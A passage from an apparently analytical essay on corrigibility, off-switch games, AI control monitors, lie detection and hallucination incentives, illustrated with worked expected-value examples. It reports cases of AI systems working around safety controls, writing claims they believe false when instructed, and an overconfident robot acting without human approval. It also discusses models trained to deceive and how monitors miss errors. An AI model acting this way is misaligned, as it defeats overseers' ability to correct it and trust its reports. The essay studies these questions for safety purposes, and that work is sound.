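- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If she asks for shutdown, the AI is certain to shut down. The "do" means that we imagine setting her request to 0, so the condition also covers requests she would never actually make.
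- Vigilance: if E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], then H = 0. She asks for shutdown whenever, given her information, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down leaves her, on average, no worse off than neutral.

Without caution, an AI could make itself so indispensable that stopping it would be worse than almost anything it did, and even a vigilant human would then leave it running.

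Carey and Everitt prove that the three conditions together give E[U] ≥ 0. They sort the situations the human might face into two groups. In the first, continuing is worse than stopping, so a vigilant human asks for shutdown, an obedient AI complies, and the outcome is U₀. In the second, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so the expected outcome is at least U₀. Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀], and caution makes E[U₀] at least zero.

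The vigilance condition uses the true expectation, given how the AI actually behaves and what the human can see, rather than the human's own opinion of the AI. Someone who always presses the button is vigilant, though she gets no use out of the AI, but someone who is sincerely convinced by advice that is bad on average is not. The condition also has to hold with probability 1, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods for supporting human judgement to fall short of that. Human attention is also limited, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the separate problem of when to use it.

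### An off switch that nobody presses

Suppose an oracle gives advice that brings +1 when it is right and −20 when it is wrong, and that it is right 90% of the time. The expected value of following it is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

Stopping the oracle before anyone acts gives 0, so a vigilant user would stop it. But the oracle sincerely reports that it is 99% confident. A user who believes this computes

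0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−20) = +0.79

and never presses the button. Obedience still holds, because the oracle would stop at once if she asked. Vigilance fails, because her view of the situation comes from the adviser that is mistaken.

This advice is worth following only if its chance of being right exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. If the oracle had reported 90%, the user would have calculated an expected value of −1.1 and declined. Nine percentage points of overconfidence are enough to make her act instead, and the off switch works equally well in both cases.

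Now suppose the user has some other source of evidence and catches wrong answers in time with probability d, without ever rejecting a right one. The expected value becomes

0.9 − 2(1 − d)

This is positive only when d exceeds 0.55. If she also rejects a fifth of the right answers, the 0.9 falls to 0.72 and d has to exceed 0.64. In the earlier formula for expected harm, d corresponds to c, the chance of catching an error in time.

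A perfect off switch adds 2d to the value of the advice, where d is the share of errors the user catches, so it adds nothing when d = 0. If the switch works only with probability s, it adds 2 × s × d. A switch that fails one time in ten adds 1.44 if the user catches 80% of errors, while a perfect switch adds only 0.2 if the user catches 10%. Corrigibility research raises s, which is already close to 1 for an oracle that doesn't resist being stopped.

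All this assumes that the user stops the oracle before anyone acts on its advice. Shutting down the oracle after a patient has taken the wrong dose doesn't undo the harm. U₀ is then the same as U, so its expected value is also −1.1 and caution fails. Vigilance now holds whatever the user does, because stopping is no better than continuing. An honest error can therefore make vigilance fail before people act and caution fail afterwards, even though the oracle is obedient throughout.

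Switching an AI off as a precaution can also do harm if people have come to depend on it. If a hospital has dismissed its pharmacists because an AI checks the prescriptions, switching the AI off may harm patients, even though it never tried to make itself indispensable.

Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average outcome. If the oracle's 99% were accurate, a vigilant user would be right to follow the advice, but one user in a hundred would still lose 20. If everybody relied on the same answer, there would be a 1% chance that they all lost 20 at once.

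Carey and Everitt also consider an AI that shuts itself down whenever it should, without waiting for a request. They call this shutdown alignment, and combined with caution it gives the same guarantee. It doesn't help here, because an honestly mistaken oracle doesn't know that it should shut down. Both approaches need either the human or the AI to recognise bad advice, and in the example neither does.

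*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An AI policy can meet the shutdown criteria and still do harm on average, or do good while violating them. Nayebi's own design guarantees benefit, but the proof assumes vigilance and caution, so it doesn't cover the user who believes the 99% figure.

### The off-switch game

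Carey and Everitt's conditions describe how an AI behaves but don't explain why it would accept being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation based on the AI's uncertainty. In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human and is considering an action worth U_a to her, but it is unsure what U_a is. It can act at once without asking her, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off.

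The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

**Δ = E[π(U_a) × U_a] − max(E[U_a], 0)**

Here π(U_a) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U_a. A rational human allows good actions and blocks bad ones, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

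If the robot shares the oracle's overconfident belief, a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −20, acting at once is worth 0.79 to it. Waiting is worth 0.99 because the human would block the bad case. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is therefore 0.2, so it waits. With the accurate 90%, the incentive would be 0.9. The incentive shrinks to zero as the robot approaches certainty.

That small margin disappears if the human sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible human with

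π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β))

where a larger β means more random decisions. With β = 1, she wrongly blocks a +1 action 27% of the time and almost never allows a −20 one. Waiting is now worth only 0.72 to the overconfident robot, so it acts without her. A robot with accurate beliefs gets 0.66 from waiting and 0 from its best alternative, so it still waits for the same human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn that overconfident AIs will be hard to correct. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so exaggerating its doubt would make it less useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's related result that an AI can resist correction even within this framework if it starts with wrong beliefs about a human's values or rationality.

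People decide whether to act on each of an oracle's answers, so the oracle behaves like a robot that always waits. But the guarantee also requires a human who can tell good proposals from bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit that, in the original game, the human knows what the action is worth to her and the robot doesn't. This assumption is reasonable if the robot is uncertain about her tastes, but it poorly describes an engineer who asks whether a bridge will hold because she doesn't know.

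The off-switch game covers some honest errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot may lack a key fact that the human has, and so choose an action she knows would be disastrous. If a chatbot suggests a joke about death to someone who is at a funeral, she can decide not to tell it. An off switch, or the freedom to ignore advice, protects people from errors about things they know better than the AI does.

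### When people and AI know different things

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only her AI assistant knows whether the deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives these payoffs:

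| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code gives a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits for the user's approval and can't tell her what it has seen, she does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. So an AI that shares a rational human's goals can still have reason to act without her approval when it knows something she doesn't.

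Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always leave the decision to the human if its observations add nothing to hers, and that it never needs to wait for her if hers add nothing to its own. Between these extremes there is no steady trend, and in some of their examples the AI defers less often when the human knows more or when the AI knows less. An AI that wrongly believed it knew everything the human knows would conclude that it never needs to wait.

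If the assistant can report everything it has observed, it can always wait and let the user make every decision. In the file example, this raises the average to 2. An oracle works the same way, so the example also shows what an honest mistake does.

Suppose the assistant sincerely mistakes a share m of modern code for legacy code, and the user trusts its reports. On version 1.0 she then runs code that crashes her computer, and on version 2.0 she refuses code that would have worked. The average payoff becomes

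2 − 2.5m

She would get 1 without any report, so she would do better to ignore the assistant once m exceeds 0.4. Her average is −0.5 if the assistant gets all modern code wrong. The assistant defers to her every time and she makes every decision, but the mistake still reaches her computer.

Garber and colleagues' theorems don't apply to this mistaken assistant. The theorems assume that both sides understand the structure of the game, including how observations relate to the facts. Garber and colleagues leave the case where the two sides start with different beliefs for future work. They show that allowing more communication never lowers the payoff when both sides play optimally, but a user who trusts unreliable reports isn't playing optimally, though she may have no way of knowing it.

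In Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the danger is a warning that never comes. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that its planned grasp will topple the stack. The floor operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, which would cost 840, and otherwise expects a gain of 430. Her estimate is

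0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

so she would let the robot go ahead. The robot expects her to approve whatever it asks, and asking costs 100, so it doesn't ask and the stack falls. Tong's remedy is an agreed signal. If the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, and the operator understands this, she stops it every time it asks.

The signal is useful, but it depends on the robot knowing about the hazard. If the robot mistakes a collapsed bracket for a sound one, it stays silent, and the operator now takes that silence to mean the rack is safe. If the robot misses one hazard in five, about 8% of the racks it passes are still dangerous. That is far better than 30%, but an operator who treats silence as proof of safety will stop looking for the remaining hazards.

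People can also learn from results. Tong derives bounds on how many results T a human needs to see, on average, before she starts to intervene:

**L/η ≤ E[T] ≤ (L + M)/η**

L is how far her belief has to move, measured in log odds. η is the average evidence in each result, and M is the most a single result can add.

The formula also applies to the oracle that is right 90% of the time but reports 99%. Suppose the user starts with a 5% probability that the true figure is 90%, and should stop following the advice once that probability passes 42%. Then L = 2.61, η = 0.144 and M = 2.30, so she needs between 18 and 34 results on average, and two or three of them will be losses of 20. This assumes she promptly sees how every piece of advice turns out. Someone who makes such a decision once in her life can't learn this way, though thousands of users who pooled their results could.

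### A duty to inform

Some versions of corrigibility require more than a working switch. The third requirement of Soares and colleagues includes telling programmers about broken safety measures. Paul Christiano uses the word much more broadly in an essay also called *Corrigibility*. He wants AI systems that help him find and correct his mistakes, stay informed about what the systems are doing, avoid unpleasant surprises and make better decisions.

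Carey and Everitt build a similar duty into their definition. They require the AI to ensure that the human is vigilant, which may mean telling her whatever she needs to know to stop it at the right time. The overconfident oracle fails that standard, even though it is sincere and obedient. But the definition only rules out the error and doesn't provide a way to prevent it. Carey and Everitt also note that one proposed method, causal indifference, removes an AI's incentive to influence shutdown requests but gives it no incentive to inform people properly.

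A duty to inform could prevent a good deal of harm from omissions. An adviser might state what its answer assumes, say which facts it lacks, or ask what the user intends to do. In the bromide case, asking what the chloride substitute was for might have been enough. But an adviser can't disclose a mistake it doesn't know about, so the duty helps most when the adviser already has the relevant information or some reason for doubt.

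Nayebi sets a stricter standard. The proposed AI ranks five goals, with deference to humans first and ordinary usefulness last. The third goal, truthfulness, scores +1 if every sentence the AI utters is true and −1 otherwise, even if the AI believed what it said. Because truth depends partly on facts the AI can't observe, it can guarantee a +1 only by saying nothing or by limiting itself to what it can observe.

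Nayebi suggests scoring statements in practice with retrieved documents and factual tests such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. This would reduce honest errors to the extent that the documents and tests are right. It would also reduce them in a model with no off switch, because the benefit comes from training for accuracy.

### Correcting a known error

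Corrigibility is most useful against honest error after somebody has found the mistake. Soares and colleagues observed in 2015 that people who discovered a bug in an AI system of that time could stop the system and modify it. Correcting a false belief among human experts can take years, because each expert has to hear about the error and change their mind. A developer can correct a shared model once for everyone who uses it, which partly offsets the danger that the model gives them all the same wrong answer.

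A correction prevents more harm the earlier it comes. In the earlier example, 30 people are harmed for every 10,000 decisions. The table shows how many people are harmed before the correction takes effect, assuming the AI advises on 10,000 decisions a day.

| | Correction takes 1 day | Correction takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery takes 10 days | 330 | 1,200 |
| Discovery takes 90 days | 2,730 | 3,600 |

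A system that is easy to correct spares 870 people in either row, which is a large benefit, but discovering the error 80 days sooner spares 2,400. Testing and follow-up of results determine how soon the error is discovered. Until someone discovers it, the error continues to do harm, however easy the model is to correct.

Developers also have to choose between correction and shutdown. Switching the model off ends the harm at once but takes away the 9,900 good answers in every 10,000. A targeted correction keeps those answers, but it usually takes longer and may introduce new mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to block the affected topic immediately and restore it after testing a correction. None of these measures affects copies that other people have downloaded and run themselves.

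Correcting the model also doesn't reach people who are still following its old advice. The man in the bromide case took it for three months. If the developer had corrected the model in the second week, the man would probably have kept taking bromide, because he already had his answer and no reason to ask again. Carmakers handle this problem by recalling cars they have already sold. An AI developer could similarly notify everyone who received the wrong answer, but only if it keeps records of their conversations, and many users would rather it didn't.

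## Monitors that read the model for bad intent or for doubt

Nobody can correct a wrong answer until somebody notices it. Developers already run software that monitors what their models do and write, and sometimes what goes on inside them, but most of it looks for bad intent, which an honest mistake doesn't involve. Signs of doubt, such as different answers to the same question, are more useful, but they don't reveal the errors a model makes with full confidence.

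### The model as an untrusted insider

AI control assumes that no test before release can rule out a model working against its developers. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending AI systems against backdoors and secret loyalties, compares this to "zero trust" network security, which keeps checking a user or machine after letting it in. The developer keeps checking the model for as long as people use it and blocks anything that looks malicious. A company can then get useful work from a model it doesn't fully trust. Researchers disagree about whether control targets the main danger, since some worry more that an AI will give bad advice about whether the next AI is safe.

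Shah and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted insider. Because having the best available monitor read every output would be expensive, they propose that a cheap monitor read them all and pass the most suspicious or unclear ones to a more capable monitor.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) adapts US government programmes that try to reach employees who are "on the path to a hostile, negligent, or damaging act". For AI, the paper proposes monitoring that looks for misaligned actions, reports them and blocks them. It gives carelessness much less attention, and even a monitor for carelessness would miss many honest errors, because a careful adviser can still be wrong.

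OpenAI has one of its models review sessions in which other models write code for its staff, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). The reviewing model checks the other models' tool use and written reasoning for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or with security rules, and sends suspicious cases to people.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports on similar monitoring, which found that the model had worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked, apparently to finish a user's task. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. A second system turned these into plain-language descriptions, and an AI investigator looked for places where the descriptions differed from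 what the model had written.

### Why a sincere mistake raises no alarm

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant for a child's dose of a drug, and the guideline is 15 milligrams per kilogram. The child weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms), but someone typed "44 kg" into the record. The assistant multiplies 15 by 44 and answers 660 milligrams, when the right dose is 300.

An action monitor shows that the assistant read a permitted record and answered the question. A reasoning monitor shows a correct multiplication and no sign of ill intent. A lie detector shows that the answer matches what the model represents as true. In the arrangement Shah and colleagues propose, the less capable monitor would probably clear the answer, so the more capable one would never receive it. The child gets more than twice the right dose even though every monitor has worked as designed.

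In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors: an AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning, a detector that uses the probabilities the model assigns to particular answers, and two probes of the model's activations. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so random guessing scores 0.5.

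When models were prompted to lie, the detectors generally worked better on more capable models. They did worse on 13 models that the team had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The judge of written reasoning scored 0.82 on these models, and the other detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The judge had an advantage because the team had used written reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

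For the tests with prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly when nothing pushed it to lie. They had to do this to be sure a false answer was a lie. As a result, these tests contain almost no sincere errors, so a high score shows that a detector can separate lies from true answers but is little evidence of how it handles honest errors.

Suppose such a detector wrongly flags 18% of an honest adviser's answers. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, it would flag 1,800. If it flags honest mistakes at the same rate as correct answers, about 18 of the flagged answers would be harmful, the same number a reviewer would expect to find by picking 1,800 answers at random.

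It is also hard to know when a model is lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and it may instead have come to believe the claim or just learned to produce the words. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If such a model is sincere, a detector is right not to flag it, but the test counts that as a missed lie. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful as one tool among several.

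### What MASK measures

An honest mistake can get full marks on the MASK benchmark from Ren and colleagues, which pressures models to say something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, including requests to make up statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods and stand by an earlier false statement. An AI judge extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares it with the model's belief.

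One question is about the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The other figures in this table are invented to show how the scoring works.

| Model's belief | What it says under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Honest | Accurate |
| 11.4% | 4% | Lie | Accurate |
| 15% | 15% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| 15% | 11.4% | Lie | Inaccurate |

MASK is meant to measure whether a model says what it believes, so it rightly gives an honest error the same honesty score as an honest correct answer. If the correct figure is 11.4%, a model that believes and states 15% is making an honest error. If it believed 15% but said 11.4%, MASK would count it as lying, even though the statement would be true.

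Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. They list lie rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. No model they show was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The remaining cases included evasions and questions on which the model had no consistent belief. Neither counts as a lie, so a model with no consistent beliefs would get a perfect honesty score.

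The measurements seem reasonably sound. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones in 86.4% of a sample of 150 cases. When the team later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies matched their verdict 83.6% of the time. Adding an instruction to be honest improved the honesty score of one small model, Llama-2-7B, by 12.2%. Such an instruction can stop a model from saying 4% when it believes 11.4%, but it can't correct a model that believes 15%.

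A later result shows how much honesty under pressure can differ from accuracy. Anthropic ran MASK's public questions on Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026 and found that it was less honest than the other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. It was more willing to write things it believed to be false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when the operator's instructions called for it. But it did better than every Claude model except Mythos 5 on a test of factual knowledge without web search, and the small gap between those two was within the margin of error. A hospital choosing an adviser by its MASK score could have rejected one of Anthropic's most accurate available models.

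The moon-landing lies were also easy to see. The model wrote in its reasoning that the claims were false but fairly harmless, so it went along with them. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch this kind of falsehood, but not a sincere one based on a factual mistake.

### Mistakes that show in the reasoning

A monitor that reads the assistant's reasoning can catch some honest errors if it is instructed to look for them. Suppose the child's record correctly lists a weight of 44 pounds, but the assistant writes "weight 44 kg" in its reasoning. Anyone who compares the two can see the error. A monitor could also detect that the assistant opened two guidelines and followed one without mentioning that the other contradicted it.

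Before releasing a model, Anthropic already checks whether it misrepresents files or earlier messages and whether it leaves out facts that the user would clearly want. An automated audit scored how often this happened, among other things, in about 4,100 simulated investigations per model. Claude Mythos 5.1 misrepresented its inputs significantly less often than earlier models. Developers could also instruct the monitors that run while people use a model to look for these problems. This would take little more compute than monitoring for deception, because the monitor reads the same text.

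A model may also leave out a doubt that it could have expressed. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models six scenarios in which a company's use of generative AI was correlated with some result, but the evidence didn't show that it was the cause. Half of the 480 trials asked an academic question and half asked for practical advice. The models pointed out the weakness in the evidence in 92% to 100% of the academic answers but in only 7% to 18% of the practical ones. When the prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a justification, 1 answer in 200 included the warning.

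Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice in terms of cause and effect. Depending on the model, 71% to 100% of the answers now included the warning. Software could ask this question automatically before the user sees any advice, which would probably prevent some harm. But somebody has to know which question to ask, because asking about cause and effect won't reveal a wrong body weight.

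Anthropic's descriptions of activations revealed similar omissions. In some cases the model seemed to treat a caveat as important but left it out, and in others it made something up while representing it internally as made up. These answers aren't fully sincere, so comparing what the model represents internally with what it says can reveal them. But Anthropic mainly examined conversations that its other monitoring had already flagged, which would rarely have included an ordinary wrong answer.

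Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of how a model reaches an answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a test question. The hint often changed the models' answers, but they acknowledged it in their reasoning in only 20% to 30% of those cases. If a misleading detail in a patient's file influences an answer in the same way, a monitor may find nothing in the reasoning to flag.

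OpenAI's monitor reads sessions after they end. That is soon enough to investigate a suspicious coding agent, but it may be too late for a nurse who has already given the dose. A late warning can help the next patient, but it doesn't raise the expected-harm formula's c, the chance that someone catches an error in time.

### Signals of doubt

Monitors can also look for signs that a model is unsure. The simplest sign is the model's stated confidence. Okumura cites earlier research which found that models' confidence has some relation to their accuracy but is too high on especially difficult questions. Stated confidence is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where users most need it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also finds that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right, and attributes part of the problem to training on human ratings, because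 people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

Asking the same question several times can reveal a guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each answer looked equally definite, so a user who asked only once would have had no reason to doubt it. A model guessing at random among 365 dates would give the same date three times in a row only about once in 133,000 tries, so agreement is strong evidence that the model isn't guessing at random, but weaker evidence that the answer is right.

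Disagreement among a model's answers doesn't show which one is correct. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. A monitor that warned of disagreement would have helped the user, but one that picked the most common answer would have passed on an error.

Newer models still give inconsistent answers to easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, in which Google DeepMind measures what share of easy questions a model gets right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. Repeating a question can expose errors that a model makes only some of the time, but rare errors take many repetitions to find. A model that gets a sum wrong one time in ten has a 12% chance of getting it right 20 times in a row.

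Researchers can use a probe to look for doubt without asking the model anything. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's activations carry information about its uncertainty and about whether its answer is right. Researchers can train the probe, a classifier, on activations from answers they have already checked, then use it to flag likely inventions, such as a nonexistent court case. Running a probe takes less compute than asking a question 20 times, and it may detect uncertainty that doesn't show in the answer's wording. But it works only if true and false answers differ inside the model, and they may differ little if the model learned a false statement from many sources, as it would a true one.

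### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain, without assuming any bad intent, why models invent facts. They show that a base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text but has had no further training, would make errors even if every training document were true.

Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Take a set of statements of which half are valid and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can sort them if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly is giving too much probability to errors or too little to valid statements, and its own writing will then tend to contain errors. The result is approximately

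**error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting**

If a well-calibrated base model would wrongly sort 10% of statements into valid and erroneous, at least about 20% of what it writes will be wrong, provided that plausible errors greatly outnumber valid statements. Birthdays are an example, because there is no pattern to learn and each true date has 364 false alternatives. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

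Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine of them gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 30% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions scores about 30 if it guesses and 0 if it admits it doesn't know. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to build models that guess. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores higher than admitting ignorance whenever the search fails.

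A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −t, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − t(1 − p)

Answering pays when this is greater than 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + t) > t, so the model should answer only if

**p > t/(1 + t)**

| Points lost for a wrong answer (t) | Confidence above which answering pays |
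|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 95.2% |

The last row matches the earlier example of an oracle whose good advice was worth +1 and bad advice −20. A model trained on tests that don't penalize wrong answers has learned to answer at any level of confidence, but a user facing these payoffs needs it to stay silent when its confidence is below about 95%.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question's instructions and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. They want this in the main benchmarks, since a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while all the others reward guessing. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm from an error, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the situation. If the threshold is explicit, the same model can learn to answer a trivia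 player with less confidence than it would need to answer a nurse.

Instructions can make a large difference even without new training. *Calling the AI bluff*, by Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace for AI services, tested 16 models in September 2026 on extracting information from web pages where some of it was missing. The models made up 70.7% of the missing items. When the instructions told them to leave such items blank and not to guess, this fell to 20.2%. The test was small, with one run per model, but every model improved. The models could evidently recognise many of the gaps and had filled them anyway, so a developer or user can prevent many of these inventions by adding one sentence to the instructions.

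Some factual tests already penalise errors. On AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics and allows no web search, Anthropic subtracted the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, so t is 1. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. Since the two shares can't add up to more than 1, it got at most 21.5% of the questions wrong.

The newer model declined to answer less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer, was almost the same, so it must have added about as many wrong answers as right ones. If the penalty were 9 points instead, each extra pair of one right and one wrong answer would lower the score by 8. The two models are about equally good for a quiz, but the older one would be the safer adviser where a mistake does much more harm than a right answer does good.

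### Confident errors

None of these signals helps when a model is confidently wrong. Its stated confidence is high, it gives the same answer every time, and there may be no internal trace of doubt for a probe to find. A penalty for wrong answers won't stop it from answering either, because its estimated chance of being right is above the threshold for answering.

A model can be confidently wrong for several reasons. Kalai and colleagues note that training texts contain many factual errors, which models can learn and repeat. A question may also differ from anything in the training data without the model detecting the difference. Or the model may have received false information, as with the child's weight. High confidence is then reasonable, because the arithmetic is correct and nothing in the record suggests a mistake. An unusually high weight for the child's age might be a clue, but only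 if the record includes the age and the model compares the two.

Suppose that 70 of the 100 harmful answers in the earlier example are guesses and the other 30 come from firm false beliefs. If a monitor withholds all the guesses, and people still act on 60% of the remaining errors and catch half of those in time, the number of people harmed falls from 30 to 9, a large improvement even if the monitor also withholds some correct answers.

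But the remaining errors are the kind most likely to affect many people at once, because a model with a firm false belief tends to give everyone the same wrong answer. When a model guesses, its answers may vary between users, and some users may notice the conflict. Screening out doubtful answers can therefore cut the average harm by 70% without improving the worst case, in which thousands of people act on the same mistake.

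### How a true finding can increase harm

When a monitor misses an error, the harm is unchanged if nobody acts differently because of the monitor. The harm can grow if people trust the advice because the monitor raised no warning. This false reassurance can occur even if nobody has made a false claim.

In the earlier example, a correct finding that the model isn't scheming leads users to act on 80% of the harmful answers instead of 60%, which raises the number harmed from 30 to 40. To bring it back to 30, users would have to catch 62.5% of the errors in time instead of 50%, but reassured users are likely to check less. If they catch only 40%, the number harmed rises to 48.

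The increase from 60% to 80% is an assumption. Okumura cites reviews of research on automation bias, one of which found it especially strong when people are busy. Fluent explanations can also make advice seem more credible. A safety finding plausibly has a similar effect, but these reviews concern reliance on automated advice in general, so we can't use them to estimate the size of that effect.

More trust can also do good, because people follow more right answers. If they go from acting on 60% of all answers to acting on 80%, they follow 1,980 more right answers, and 10 more people are harmed. The change is worthwhile if the average loss per person harmed is less than 198 times the benefit of a right answer. That is probably true for recipes and travel plans but may well not be for drug doses, especially if a competent pharmacist would have given most of the same right answers.

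A finding that a model isn't scheming is also less certain than it may sound. In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues reviewed research on AI scheming and judged many of its methods too weak to support strong claims either way. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become increasingly able to tell tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. Users may trust an adviser's accuracy more because of an uncertain finding about its motives.

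The word "honest" adds to the confusion, because in everyday speech an honest answer is usually one you can rely on. Ren and colleagues complain that developers present tests of accuracy as evidence of honesty. Readers can make the opposite mistake and take a high honesty score as evidence of accuracy. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing any finding about a model's motives together with its error rate on the kinds of questions people ask it. For example, a hospital told that a model shows no sign of deception but gets 1 dose in 100 wrong would have a reason to keep pharmacists checking the doses.

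## Human approval of AI advice

Many organisations require a person to approve an AI system's advice before anyone acts on it. A pharmacist, for example, can refuse to dispense a wrong dose even if every monitor has cleared it. Approval can stop honest errors as well as lies because the approver judges the answer, not the motive behind it. In the expected-harm formula, approval lowers a, the chance that people act on a wrong answer. But the approver has to recognise bad advice, just as a vigilant person at the off switch must. Researchers have measured how often people accept wrong advice, and much of the evidence comes from studies of doctors.

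### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Advice can be right or wrong, and people can follow it or reject it, which gives four cases:

| | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong advice | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. Suppose an approver accepts 99% of the 10,000 answers in the earlier example, of which 100 are harmful. The 100 answers she rejects could be exactly the harmful ones, or they could all be good ones, and she would agree with the AI equally often in both cases. Her accuracy is a poor measure too, since she would be right 99% of the time if she approved everything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes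 that people's stated trust in a system doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately.

Someone who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. Many researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures based on this method, which von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, also use:

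- Relative self-reliance: when the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, how often she keeps her answer.
- Relative AI reliance: when the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, how often she switches to the AI's answer.

Ideally both would be 1. But an approver with a good self-reliance score can still approve many wrong answers. Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. The approver's own answer is right on 70 of them and she keeps it 49 times, so her relative self-reliance is 0.7. On the other 30 she makes the same mistake as the AI, so she approves its answers. The measure leaves these out because nobody can tell whether the advice influenced her. In total she approves 51 of the 100 wrong answers, and we need this over-reliance rate of 51% to judge her as a safeguard.

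The pattern of an AI's errors also affects how well people judge when to rely on it. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 lay people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants had more trouble relying on the AI appropriately when it had learned from data with too many dengue cases.

### Wrong suggestions about medical images

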